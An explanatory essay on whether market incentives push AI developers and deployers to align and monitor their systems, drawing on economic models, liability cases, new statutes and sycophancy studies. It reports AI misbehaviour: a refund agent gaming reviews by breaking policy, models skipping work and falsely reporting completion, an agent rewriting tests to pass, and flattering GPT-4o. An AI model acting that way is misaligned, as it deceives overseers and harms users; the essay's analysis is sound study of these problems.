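# Whether companies deploying AI systems have incentives to monitor and align them

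## What the question is and the terms it needs

Companies that train or deploy AI systems lose money when those systems misbehave. They pay refunds and damages, repair what broke, and sometimes lose customers. So they have some incentive to make their systems behave well and to monitor them, even if no law requires it. The strength and limits of that incentive affect how much governments need to do.

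In *Preventing agentic AI drift* (2026), Amla describes a company that gave an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, the power to approve refunds. A customer persuaded the agent to grant a refund that company policy did not allow, then posted a glowing public review. Although nobody had hacked it, the agent linked the refund to the praise and began granting refunds more freely. Digital Today attributes the case to Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, and Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report drawing on CNBC, credits IBM with the discovery. IBM and Amla's employer, Kyndryl, both sell services to companies that run AI, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

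The *developer* is the company that trained a model and sells access to it, and the *deployer* is the company that uses the model in its own business. A developer that uses its own model to answer its own customers is both. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* describes how Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, upgraded its shopping assistant, Olive, with Google's Gemini. Here Google is the developer, Woolworths is the deployer, and the shopper who types to Olive is the *user*.

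A *third party* is anyone harmed by the system who neither sold it nor bought it. The hardware chain Bunnings had to tighten its assistant after it gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, which is illegal for unlicensed customers to do in Queensland. If a cord wired that way had started a fire next door, the neighbour would have been a third party. The shopper would strictly have been one too, but the shopper at least has a contract with the store.

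*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its operator intends. The refund agent was misaligned because the retailer wanted its policy applied and the agent was trying to get good reviews. Alignment doesn't require the operator's intention to be good. If a retailer told its agent to refuse refunds that consumer law guarantees, a perfectly aligned agent would refuse them.

*Monitoring* means recording and checking what a deployed system does, so that someone can find and stop bad behaviour. The retailer, for example, might have logged every refund and compared the log with its policy each week. This would not have changed the agent's goal, only how long the agent could pursue it. Paying staff to read transcripts all day is expensive, so *AI-assisted oversight* uses other AI models for part of the checking. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) gives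 the example of Petri, an auditor model that takes a target model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery, while a separate judge model scores the result. A retailer could similarly use a second model to check its refund log.

*Interpretability* covers methods for reading what happens inside a model rather than judging it by its outputs. A *probe*, for instance, is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as a forbidden topic. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, the reasoning before an action or an answer. Checking that text counts as monitoring because the text is an output.

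### The case for optimism

A retailer buys an AI agent to apply its refund policy. If the agent grants refunds the policy does not allow, the product is defective, and the retailer will look for another supplier. Developers whose models follow instructions therefore take customers from developers whose models do not, even without regulation.

The argument gets stronger as AI systems take on more responsibility. A retailer might let an unreliable agent handle £20 refunds but would never let it handle supplier payments, so a developer that can demonstrate reliability can win work that its rivals cannot. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called distrust the primary barrier to better adoption of AI in the economy, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He meant this as a criticism, because he thinks developers should build tools for particular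 purposes instead of general replacements for people. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Want to win the AGI race?*, went further and argued that the ability to align a very capable system could become the binding constraint on deploying it at all. He suggested that no company could use a future model across the economy without some assurance that it would not break the law. But much of the pressure he described comes from governments, the press, boards and employees, so only part of his argument holds without a regulator.

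Some evidence supports this side. Companies do respond quickly to visible faults. Woolworths adjusted Olive after customers shared screenshots of it rambling about its "mother". *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its agent after it wrongly confirmed to a customer that a subscription price would more than double. Among developers, Rinehart reports that misalignment scores in Petri's tests fell sharply over 2025 while models grew more capable. He found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved but xAI did not, and he credits competition for the improvement. The scores fit that account, but Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, valued Petri because it gave the company a metric to "hill-climb on", meaning to improve by repeated adjustment. Working on a score this way may improve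 the score more than the behaviour. Rinehart sees no guarantee that the trend will hold for much more capable models.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, was similarly optimistic for different reasons. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those then specialising in long-term AI risk did nothing more. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the figure unusually large, and Shah considered it extremely rough.

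Shah's main reason was that progress would be gradual. He argued that systems that improve step by step will fail in small ways before they can fail catastrophically, and that developers will correct the small failures and learn something they can use on the next system. He cited fairness as a precedent. Someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. He expected deception to be discovered in the same way, in an early and survivable case. He also expected more capable models to be easier to interpret, because they would learn concepts that people use too.

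Shah's estimate depends on AI progress being gradual. He put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more, if a system went from below human level to 10,000 times human level within a week, though he trusted that number even less than his others.

Shah argued from the care and self-interest of the people who build AI, and buyers hardly figure in his argument. Extinction would kill developers too, so he doubted that they would race ahead with no thought for safety. That gives them a much weaker reason to avoid smaller harms, such as a retailer's lost refunds or a kitchen fire, because they bear little of the loss. Shah expected others to disagree with him about whether developers would fix the cause of a fault or only patch its symptoms and redeploy. He said that case studies of how people had handled earlier technologies could change his mind.

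### Seeming to work and working

Buyers reward what they can observe. In a comment on Aschenbrenner's essay, a reader called Akash objected that commercial incentives push companies to make a system *appear* to do what users want, which is different from making one that actually does it, or one that keeps doing it as it becomes more capable. The refund agent fits this objection well. Its customer reviews were improving, so a retailer that watched only the reviews would have renewed the contract.

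Akash expected developers to spend heavily on preventing public embarrassments, such as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and to neglect research on models that deceive their overseers. Another commenter saw only about a 25% chance that glaring failures would force companies to solve the harder problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot check. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note that alignment work has both commercial and safety value, and therefore advise governments to support specifically the work that reduces accidents or misuse.

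A more recent account, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), from the safety research group Redwood Research, is based mostly on work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with fuzzy instructions, Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts and then reported that it had finished. When asked directly whether it had completed the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Opus 4.6 did better but still had the problem. The essay argues that models are getting better at making their work *seem* good faster than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. The suspected cause is training that reinforced *reward hacking*, or earning a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. Having a second model review the work helped, but some reviewers believed write-ups that overstated what the first model had done.

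This is one person's experience, from long unattended runs on very difficult tasks, and Redwood Research acknowledges that ordinary use would show less of the behaviour. That may be why others see the same period differently. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues, though not fully convinced, that models' alignment with what their users intend "is basically happening". Redwood Research also expects market pressure to help. It estimates about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, because customers notice it and developers want it gone. It expects the problem to persist in work where human experts often disagree about quality.

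### The spending rule and its gaps

A firm acting in its own interest spends on safety until the last pound spent saves it one pound of its own losses. If *x* is what it spends and *D*(*x*) is the losses it then expects to bear, the firm minimises *x* + *D*(*x*), so it stops where −*D*′(*x*) = 1. Spending here includes the *alignment tax*, which is the money, speed or capability the firm gives up by choosing a safer system over a less safe one.

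Suppose an AI agent's errors cost a retailer £300,000 a year. A cap on the size of refunds costs £20,000 and prevents £200,000 of the loss. A second model that reads the transcripts costs £30,000 and prevents another £60,000. A full audit by staff would cost £50,000 and prevent £25,000 more. The retailer buys the cap and the second model, declines the audit, and accepts the remaining £40,000 loss. This is reasonable so far, since perfect safety would cost more than it is worth. But suppose the audit would also catch bad wiring advice that does £40,000 of damage a year to neighbours' homes. It would then prevent £65,000 of harm for £50,000, yet the retailer would still decline it because its own savings would be only £25,000.

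The rule can leave a firm spending too little in three ways.

A retailer that has noticed only a third of its losses will budget for only that third. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, quoted by Știrile ProTV, says autonomous systems often fail silently and at scale, with small errors building up before the organisation notices. In one case from the same report, a drinks maker's system mistook new holiday labels for an error signal and kept ordering production, which left several hundred thousand surplus cans.

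*Losses others bear.* In economics, an *externality* is a cost that a firm's choice imposes on others and that the firm does not pay. The neighbour's fire is an externality unless the neighbour can make somebody pay for it. Contracts can also shift losses onto others. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that the American retailer changed its terms so that purchases by a Gemini-based shopping agent count as authorised by the customer who switched it on. Target's usual returns policy still applies, which softens the effect, but Target has less reason to prevent errors that its customers pay for.

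*Correlated failure* means that many systems fail together more often than they would by chance, either because the failures share a cause or because one sets off another. Woolworths and Target both build on Gemini, for example, so one flaw in Gemini could cause failures at both in the same week. Each retailer budgets for its own losses but not for what its failure adds to the losses of others. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has sketched an extreme version in which human oversight of a whole automated economy gradually breaks down.

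### What "without regulation" means

Companies that deploy AI are still subject to existing law when there is no AI regulation. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Airline employees later said this was not possible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ruled against the airline at a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) puts the award, with fees,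 at 812.02 Canadian dollars. That sum alone would not pay for much monitoring, but the tribunal needed no AI statute to award it. Australian consumer law likewise holds retailers to what their chatbots tell shoppers about refunds, according to Inside Retail.

"Without regulation" means that no AI-specific statute requires companies to align, test or monitor their systems. Contracts, general consumer law and liability in court still apply. Until recently, this was close to the actual situation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that most risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

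Several such statutes now apply or soon will. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) covers the California and New York laws, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois one, and *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) covers the European powers.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers.
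- The EU's AI Act has, since 2 August 2026, let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
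- Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, and from 2028 it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

These duties fall on developers, so a retailer's refund agent is still governed mostly by contracts, consumer law and the courts. The duties also make recent evidence about developers' incentives harder to interpret. A safety framework that a company published in 2023 is fair evidence of what its own incentives produced, but one from 2026 may only be evidence of what California requires. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and these are hard to classify because some of the companies could already expect the statutes.

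## How much a firm invests when the losses are its own

A firm that keeps spending until the last pound spent saves just one pound of its own losses may spend a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how quickly spending reduces those losses. In 2002, two researchers at the University of Maryland calculated how much such a firm would spend on computer security, and a recent model of spending on AI safety uses one of their curves relating spending to losses.

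### The 37% result

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Let *L* be the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. Let *v*, the vulnerability, be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The firm then expects to lose *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm chooses the *z* that maximises the loss it avoids minus the money it spends:

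[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

They made three assumptions about *S*. Perfectly safe information stays safe whatever the firm spends. If the firm spends nothing, the risk stays the same. Each additional dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, and as spending grows, the risk approaches zero without reaching it.

These assumptions show only that the firm should spend less than the expected loss, *vL*. To find a tighter limit, Gordon and Loeb picked two families of curves. The first is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive security spending is, and the second is *S* = *v*^(α*z*+1). In both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is usually well below that.

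Suppose a firm expects to lose $400,000 and is on a curve from the first family where β = 1 and the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk. It should stop at $100,000, which is 25% of the original expected loss, even though it still expects to lose $200,000. A second $100,000 would cut the risk from a half to a third of its original level, which saves only about $67,000. When β = 1, no firm on such a curve should spend more than 25% of its original expected loss, whatever the other numbers are. So a firm can follow the rule perfectly and leave half of the risk in place.

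In the second family, very vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. With *L* at $400,000 and the same α as before, the firm should spend money only if *v* lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, protection achieves too little to justify its cost. Gordon and Loeb gave the example of a company trying to sell one of its business units. News of the sale can leak through so many people that watching them all is too expensive. A retailer whose AI agent gives a refund to nearly anyone who argues with it might be in a similar position, except that the retailer can also switch the agent off.

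The 37% figure does not apply to every curve that meets its inventors' assumptions, a question they had left open. Kjell Hausken soon found the first counterexamples, using curves that broke several of the assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then constructed curves that met all of them and on which the firm should spend almost 50% of its expected loss. If the curve's second derivative need not be continuous, the figure can be arbitrarily close to 100%. These curves describe a threat that the firm can remove almost completely for a fixed price. If each dollar buys nearly as much protection as the last, and the full price is slightly below the expected loss, the firm should pay nearly the full price.

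The amount a firm should spend on security also changes when attackers respond to its defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) treats the attacker as a second player with goals and a budget, and finds that a rational firm may spend up to the full amount it could lose. This model is probably the better comparison for an AI agent that customers deliberately try to trick.

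The ceiling therefore depends on the curve, and there is little evidence about which curves are realistic. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discussed a study of e-mail viruses that favoured the second family of curves, but noted that the study had compared it only with the first. The result also assumes that the firm finds the best protection available for any given budget, as *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) observes. Few firms could claim to do this for AI agents, which they have only just begun to use.

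The figure has nevertheless become a budgeting rule for AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on reviewing and controlling what their agents do, and calls anything above that over-insuring. The mathematics does not support a general cap. The same work argues more soundly that an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot know what controlling them is worth.

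### One developer and several deployers

The firm in the 2002 model acts alone. A deployer usually buys its model from a developer that could also have made it safer, and it competes with other deployers that buy the same model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, brings in both relationships. The running example is a group of travel agencies that each add a chatbot, which may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in four stages:

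1. The developer decides how much to invest in the safety of its model, for instance by generating extra training data.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model, and the two split the gain from the deal according to their bargaining power.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to pay for, using data of its own.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

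Even when only deployers pay for accidents, the developer has a reason to care about safety, because a safer model saves deployers money and the developer can collect part of the saving in fees. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the deployers' liability to the developer without changing the total, the developer raises its fees to match and nobody's investment changes.

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

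*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety training the model has had, and *a* is what a unit would cost to supply if that training were perfect. The second term is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. It equals *b* when the model has only its baseline training, and β determines how quickly it shrinks as *n* grows. The form follows scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data increases. It is also mathematically the same as the first of the two security curves from 2002.

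The deployer weighs the accidents against the price of preventing them. Let *A* be the profit it loses when its cost per unit rises by £1, which is larger for a company that sells more. Then *bA* is what preventable accidents would cost it with baseline training only. Let λ be the price of one unit of safety data. With *k* units in total, the deployer bears *bA*/*k*^β in accident losses and λ*k* in spending, and the sum is smallest at

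*k* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The deployer invests only enough to bring the total, including what the developer has already supplied, up to *k*. If the developer has supplied more than *k*, the deployer invests nothing.

If β = 1, *bA* = £4,000,000 and λ = £1, and the developer has added nothing, the target is the square root of 4,000,000, so the deployer buys 2,000 units for £2,000. Accidents still cost it £4,000,000/2,000, or £2,000, which brings the total to £4,000. The total would have been £5,000 if it had bought either 1,000 units, leaving losses of £4,000, or 4,000 units, leaving losses of £1,000.

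A deployer at its target spends β times its remaining losses, so when β = 1 it spends as much as it still loses. When safety data works slowly, with β at one half, it tolerates £2 of losses for every £1 it spends on prevention. The example also shows that the 25% ceiling is a poor guide to a typical budget. The deployer spends £2,000, or 0.05% of a potential loss of £4 million, because the first units of data are so effective.

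If the deployer serves four times as many customers, or each accident costs it four times as much, *bA* quadruples to £16,000,000 and the target rises to 4,000 units. Spending and accident losses each double to £4,000. To hold losses at £2,000, the deployer would need 8,000 units, and the last 4,000 of those would cost £4,000 and save £2,000.

On this curve, companies take more care as they give AI systems more to do, but not enough to stop accidents from increasing. If the number of customers quadruples, each customer is safer, but the number of accidents doubles. *b* includes only the losses that the deployer bears, so it leaves out externalities such as the neighbour's fire.

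The reasoning doesn't depend on the exact formula. Tsoy gets similar behaviour from any curve on which each further unit prevents less than the one before, so *k* could also stand for hours spent reviewing transcripts. That reading fits less well, because a training example helps with every later customer, while an hour of review covers only the transcripts read in that hour.

### Why competition pulls both ways

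A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer expensive mistakes can sell bookings more cheaply. Some of its new customers would not otherwise have booked, and others come from rival agencies. The agency profits from both groups, but the industry gains little when a customer switches agencies. Each deployer therefore invests more in safety than it would if the companies were maximising their joint profit.

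The size of the effect depends on how many deployers there are and how similar their products are. The table below applies Tsoy's formulas to the example above, treating it as a market with two deployers whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical. It then adds deployers and holds everything else fixed. "Market welfare" means the companies' profits plus what consumers gain from buying the products at the going price.

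| Number of deployers | Units of safety each deployer aims for | Units that maximise industry profit | Units that maximise market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,730 | 2,290 |
| 5 | 1,650 | 1,080 | 1,710 |
| 10 | 1,330 | 670 | 1,290 |

Deployers aim above the industry's preferred level in every row, and the gap widens as rivals enter. They exceed the welfare level only in the last row. With two deployers, they never reach it, however similar their products are. Competition therefore makes companies overspend on safety from their shareholders' point of view, but from society's point of view it does so only in crowded markets.

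The deployers' own target also falls as their number grows, from 2,000 units to 1,330. Each one sells less when it has more rivals, so a given reduction in accidents per sale saves it less money, while safety data costs the same. In this model, the loss of volume outweighs the stronger incentive to compete for each sale. Making the products more alike lowers the target when they are quite different to begin with and raises it when they are already close substitutes.

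The decline eventually ends because the developer's investment benefits every deployer. As the number of deployers grows, the developer can earn more from each improvement. Once there are enough deployers, the developer supplies more safety than they would have bought for themselves, and additional deployers then raise the total.

### Why the developer may stop early

A developer's general safety data is less useful to a travel agency than data from the agency's own customers. Suppose a given number of the developer's data points is worth only the square root of that number of a deployer's own, so that 10,000 of the developer's points do as much for each deployer as 100 of its own. Suppose also that the developer's data costs a penny per point, that there are ten deployers, and that the developer gets half of any saving through a fixed fee.

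The developer makes the most profit with 62,500 data points, which cost it £625. They are worth 250 units to each deployer and save each one £250, or £2,500 across all ten. The developer receives half of that saving, £1,250, as fees, so its profit is £625. With 250,000 points, it would spend £2,500 and save the deployers £5,000. That would be the best outcome for the industry, with a joint gain of £2,500 instead of £1,875, but the developer would receive only £2,500 in fees and make no profit.

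The larger investment would leave the ten deployers £1,250 better off in total and the developer £625 worse off, so the deployers could compensate the developer and still gain. But no deployer would pay £625 alone for a benefit of £125, and each would rather the others paid, which economists call a collective-action problem. The deployers also negotiate one at a time, after the developer has invested. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the developer and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

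The shortfall in this example wastes money but does not make any chatbot less safe. Each of the ten deployers wants 1,330 units in total, so it buys 1,080 when the developer supplies 250 and would buy 830 if the developer supplied 500. A shortfall reduces safety only when the developer supplies so much that deployers buy nothing themselves, because nobody then makes up the difference.

The developer also invests more in safety when it charges for use at cost and takes its profit as a fixed subscription. Fees that rise with use make each sale more expensive for the deployer, which discourages use of the model and reduces the developer's return on safety.

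In an informal extension, Tsoy finds that competition between developers does not change investment in safety. A rival developer gives deployers a better alternative, which lowers the fees they pay. The option of switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has the same effect. If deployers actually switch, total safety is generally lower, because they lose the developer's contribution and replace only the part that pays for itself.

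### When a weak rule makes things worse

A developer has a reason to leave safety work undone if it can rely on deployers to do it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a badly placed rule can strengthen that reason enough to reduce safety. In their basic game, one developer brings a product to some level of safety, and one deployer can then raise it further. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two split in proportions agreed beforehand. Each side's cost grows with the square of the safety improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

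In the simplest case, with all the cost and revenue parameters set to one and revenue split evenly, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it further to 0.50. Each makes a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator then requires only the deployer to reach 0.49, which the product already exceeds, the developer can stop investing, because the deployer has to reach 0.49 or leave the market. The deployer makes the entire investment itself and stops at the required level. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the deployer's profit falls almost to zero.

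A weaker rule can lower safety by more than 0.01. With the same even split, a minimum of 0.38 still makes the developer stop investing, and safety drops from 0.50 to 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep investing and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both sides a share of the revenue, some rule of this kind lowers safety.

Rules that bind both the developer and the deployer can raise both safety and profits. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each side's profit rises to 0.25. Both would want this arrangement even without a regulator, but the developer could not trust the deployer to keep to it, because once the developer had invested, the deployer would earn more by doing less than it had promised.

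Deployers in Tsoy's model never behave this way. A minimum standard below the safety level they would choose themselves has no effect. A higher standard makes them raise safety, or give up the technology if it is too strict. Two assumptions explain most of the difference.

One difference between the models is how deployers respond to a less safe model. In the game where a weak rule backfires, an unregulated deployer adds 0.25 to the safety of whatever model it receives. If the developer cuts its own effort by 0.1, the final product is 0.1 less safe and the developer loses revenue. The rule removes that penalty. Tsoy's deployers aim for a fixed total level of safety and make up any shortfall with or without a rule, so a weak rule gives the developer no new reason to cut its effort.

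The models also differ in when the two sides agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on shares before anyone invests, so a developer keeps its share even if it skimps. In the travel-agency model, they bargain after the developer invests, and a less safe AI system earns a lower fee.

Real deployers probably include both kinds. A bank that tests every model against its own standard, and keeps working until the model passes, resembles the first. A small shop that puts the same filter and disclaimer on whatever model it buys is closer to the second. In that case, a weak rule aimed only at shops could do harm. The recent American statutes bind developers, so they are not the kind of rule that backfires here.

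### What the models assume away

None of this covers catastrophes. Tsoy deals only with lower-impact errors that decline smoothly with more data. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because the firm in their model cares only about average losses. A firm facing ruin would pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk, so their percentages would be too low for it. They also leave out cases where one investment protects several assets with correlated risks, which is much like the situation of companies that all build on one developer's model.

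The measure of market welfare in the table leaves out harm to the customers who suffer the accidents, except where the company pays for it. An appendix to the 2026 model adds this harm, which usually raises the ideal level of safety. There is an opposing effect, because a safer product is cheaper to supply and sells more, and the extra sales bring more of any accidents that training can't prevent. This effect is the smaller one when most of the harm is preventable. If all of it is preventable, uncompensated harm of about 8p for every £1 of the deployer's own preventable accident costs is enough to overturn the finding that ten deployers buy more safety than is ideal for society.

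The deployers are also identical, which rules out a market where a large airline and a two-person agency use the same chatbot. Tsoy finds similar behaviour when their costs differ, though without formulas as simple as these. Deployers cannot use AI to drive one another out of business, which may be unrealistic for industries that AI is changing quickly.

A more doubtful assumption is that safety never makes the product less useful. Tsoy includes the alignment tax in *a*, the cost with perfect training, arguing that the deployer has already chosen its preferred balance between safety and usefulness, so more data only brings the model closer to that balance. In practice, a travel agency that trains its chatbot not to give legal advice may find it also refuses ordinary questions about cancellations. Each increase in safety would then reduce sales as well as require spending, so the agency would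 stop investing sooner. "Safety" here also means whatever lowers the deployer's costs, which is similar to alignment with the operator but may differ from what its customers would choose.

All these models assume that the firm knows its own curve. Gordon and Loeb conceded that there is no simple procedure for estimating the chance of an attack or of its success, and a retailer with a new AI agent has even less evidence to work from. Suppose the deployer in the first example notices only a quarter of its accident losses. It takes *bA* to be £1,000,000, buys 1,000 units, and believes accidents are costing it £1,000 when the true figure is £4,000.

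## What buyers can see and what they reward

A deployer that doesn't notice most of its losses from AI errors has little reason to pay extra for a model that prevents them. How much it notices depends on how the model misbehaves. If a coding agent deletes a company's files, the company notices and may change supplier, so visible faults like this reduce the developer's sales. Flattery may increase sales, because users may enjoy it and come back to the chatbot. If an agent writes code with a security hole, the buyer may not find out for years, and hidden faults like this don't affect sales until something goes wrong.

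The same act can be visible to one buyer and hidden from another. Suppose a coding agent's program fails a test, so the agent rewrites the test to make the program pass. A programmer who reads the changes will be annoyed, but a manager who sees only the test results will think the agent did well.

### Faults that buyers notice and dislike

Companies buy agents to save staff time, and errors reduce that saving. Suppose an agent saves £20 of staff time per task and each error costs £1,000 to put right. An agent that fails on 3% of tasks loses the company £10 a task, so the company would not use it even for free. At a failure rate of 1% the agent is worth £10 a task, and at 0.5% it is worth £15. If an error costs only £20, improving the failure rate from 3% to 0.5% adds just 50p a task to the agent's value. Staff could check every result, but if each check costs £15, only £5 of the £20 saving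 is left.

Sums like these support Aschenbrenner's argument that poor alignment could limit how widely companies deploy AI. The argument applies best to software that companies buy for office tasks, where a wrong payment matters much more than a pleasant manner.

Buyers pay for reliability in general and do not care whether an error came from a lack of skill or from a model pursuing the wrong goal. A developer may earn more by making its model more capable, faster or cheaper than by studying the model's goals.

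Some evidence suggests that users punish visible faults. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many programmers considered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worse than the older Claude 3.5 because of its hallucinations and odd behaviour, even though the problems were fairly small. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people chatted with one of two OpenAI models about a decision and then said whether they wanted the same chatbot next time. Those who used the newer GPT-5.2 were about 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again than those who used the older GPT-4o, and they found it more useful. Neither finding shows how much more a buyer would pay for a more reliable model, which a developer would need to know when setting its alignment budget.

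### The flattering GPT-4o

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users more than the facts justify. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was very sycophantic. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

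The trouble probably began in training, where several reward signals score the model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

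The update then did well in most of the tests before release. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. Such tests track ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

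OpenAI decided within days to withdraw its GPT‑4o update. Staff monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the problem, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

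OpenAI withdrew the flattering version quickly and without an order from a regulator, which supports the optimists. But the company's own market test had favoured that version, and a less flattering one might have stayed in place. OpenAI did not report that anyone cancelled a subscription or used ChatGPT less, so the episode does not show that flattery lost it money. Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour, even when A/B tests show that users like them.

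### Whether people prefer flattery

Whether users prefer a flattering model depends heavily on what it competes against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that either took their side or disapproved. Those who had the supportive model rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who has no say in which chatbot the user picks.

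The alternative in that experiment was unusually harsh. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they instructed it to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may simply have disliked being told off. According to the published paper, the experiments had no neutral version, partly because users tended to read neutral answers as approval.

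The preference for flattery looks weaker in studies that include an ordinary model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an unmodified assistant 4.41 for satisfaction, about the same as two deliberately flattering ones, and a strictly objective one 3.76. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people use chatbots while making decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. They told some of the chatbots to make people feel confident in the choice they already leaned towards. Participants found these chatbots slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary ones, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want them again.

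The ordinary chatbots were sycophantic too, so that result doesn't show that people want blunt models. About 62% of the considerations they raised supported the user's first inclination, compared with 77% for the more flattering versions. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. Every one favoured the user's side, and that tendency has not increased significantly since 2024. They suggest that developers may already have found the level of flattery that users like best. The ordinary chatbots still improved people's answers to questions with a correct answer, so moderate flattery may do little harm on such questions.

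More personal conversations seem to be different. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their chosen AI gave the most useful advice.

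Users also react more to a flattering chatbot's tone than to its uncritical agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious and more when they seemed excited, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The vast majority could not tell the two apart, and participants rated both as highly reliable.

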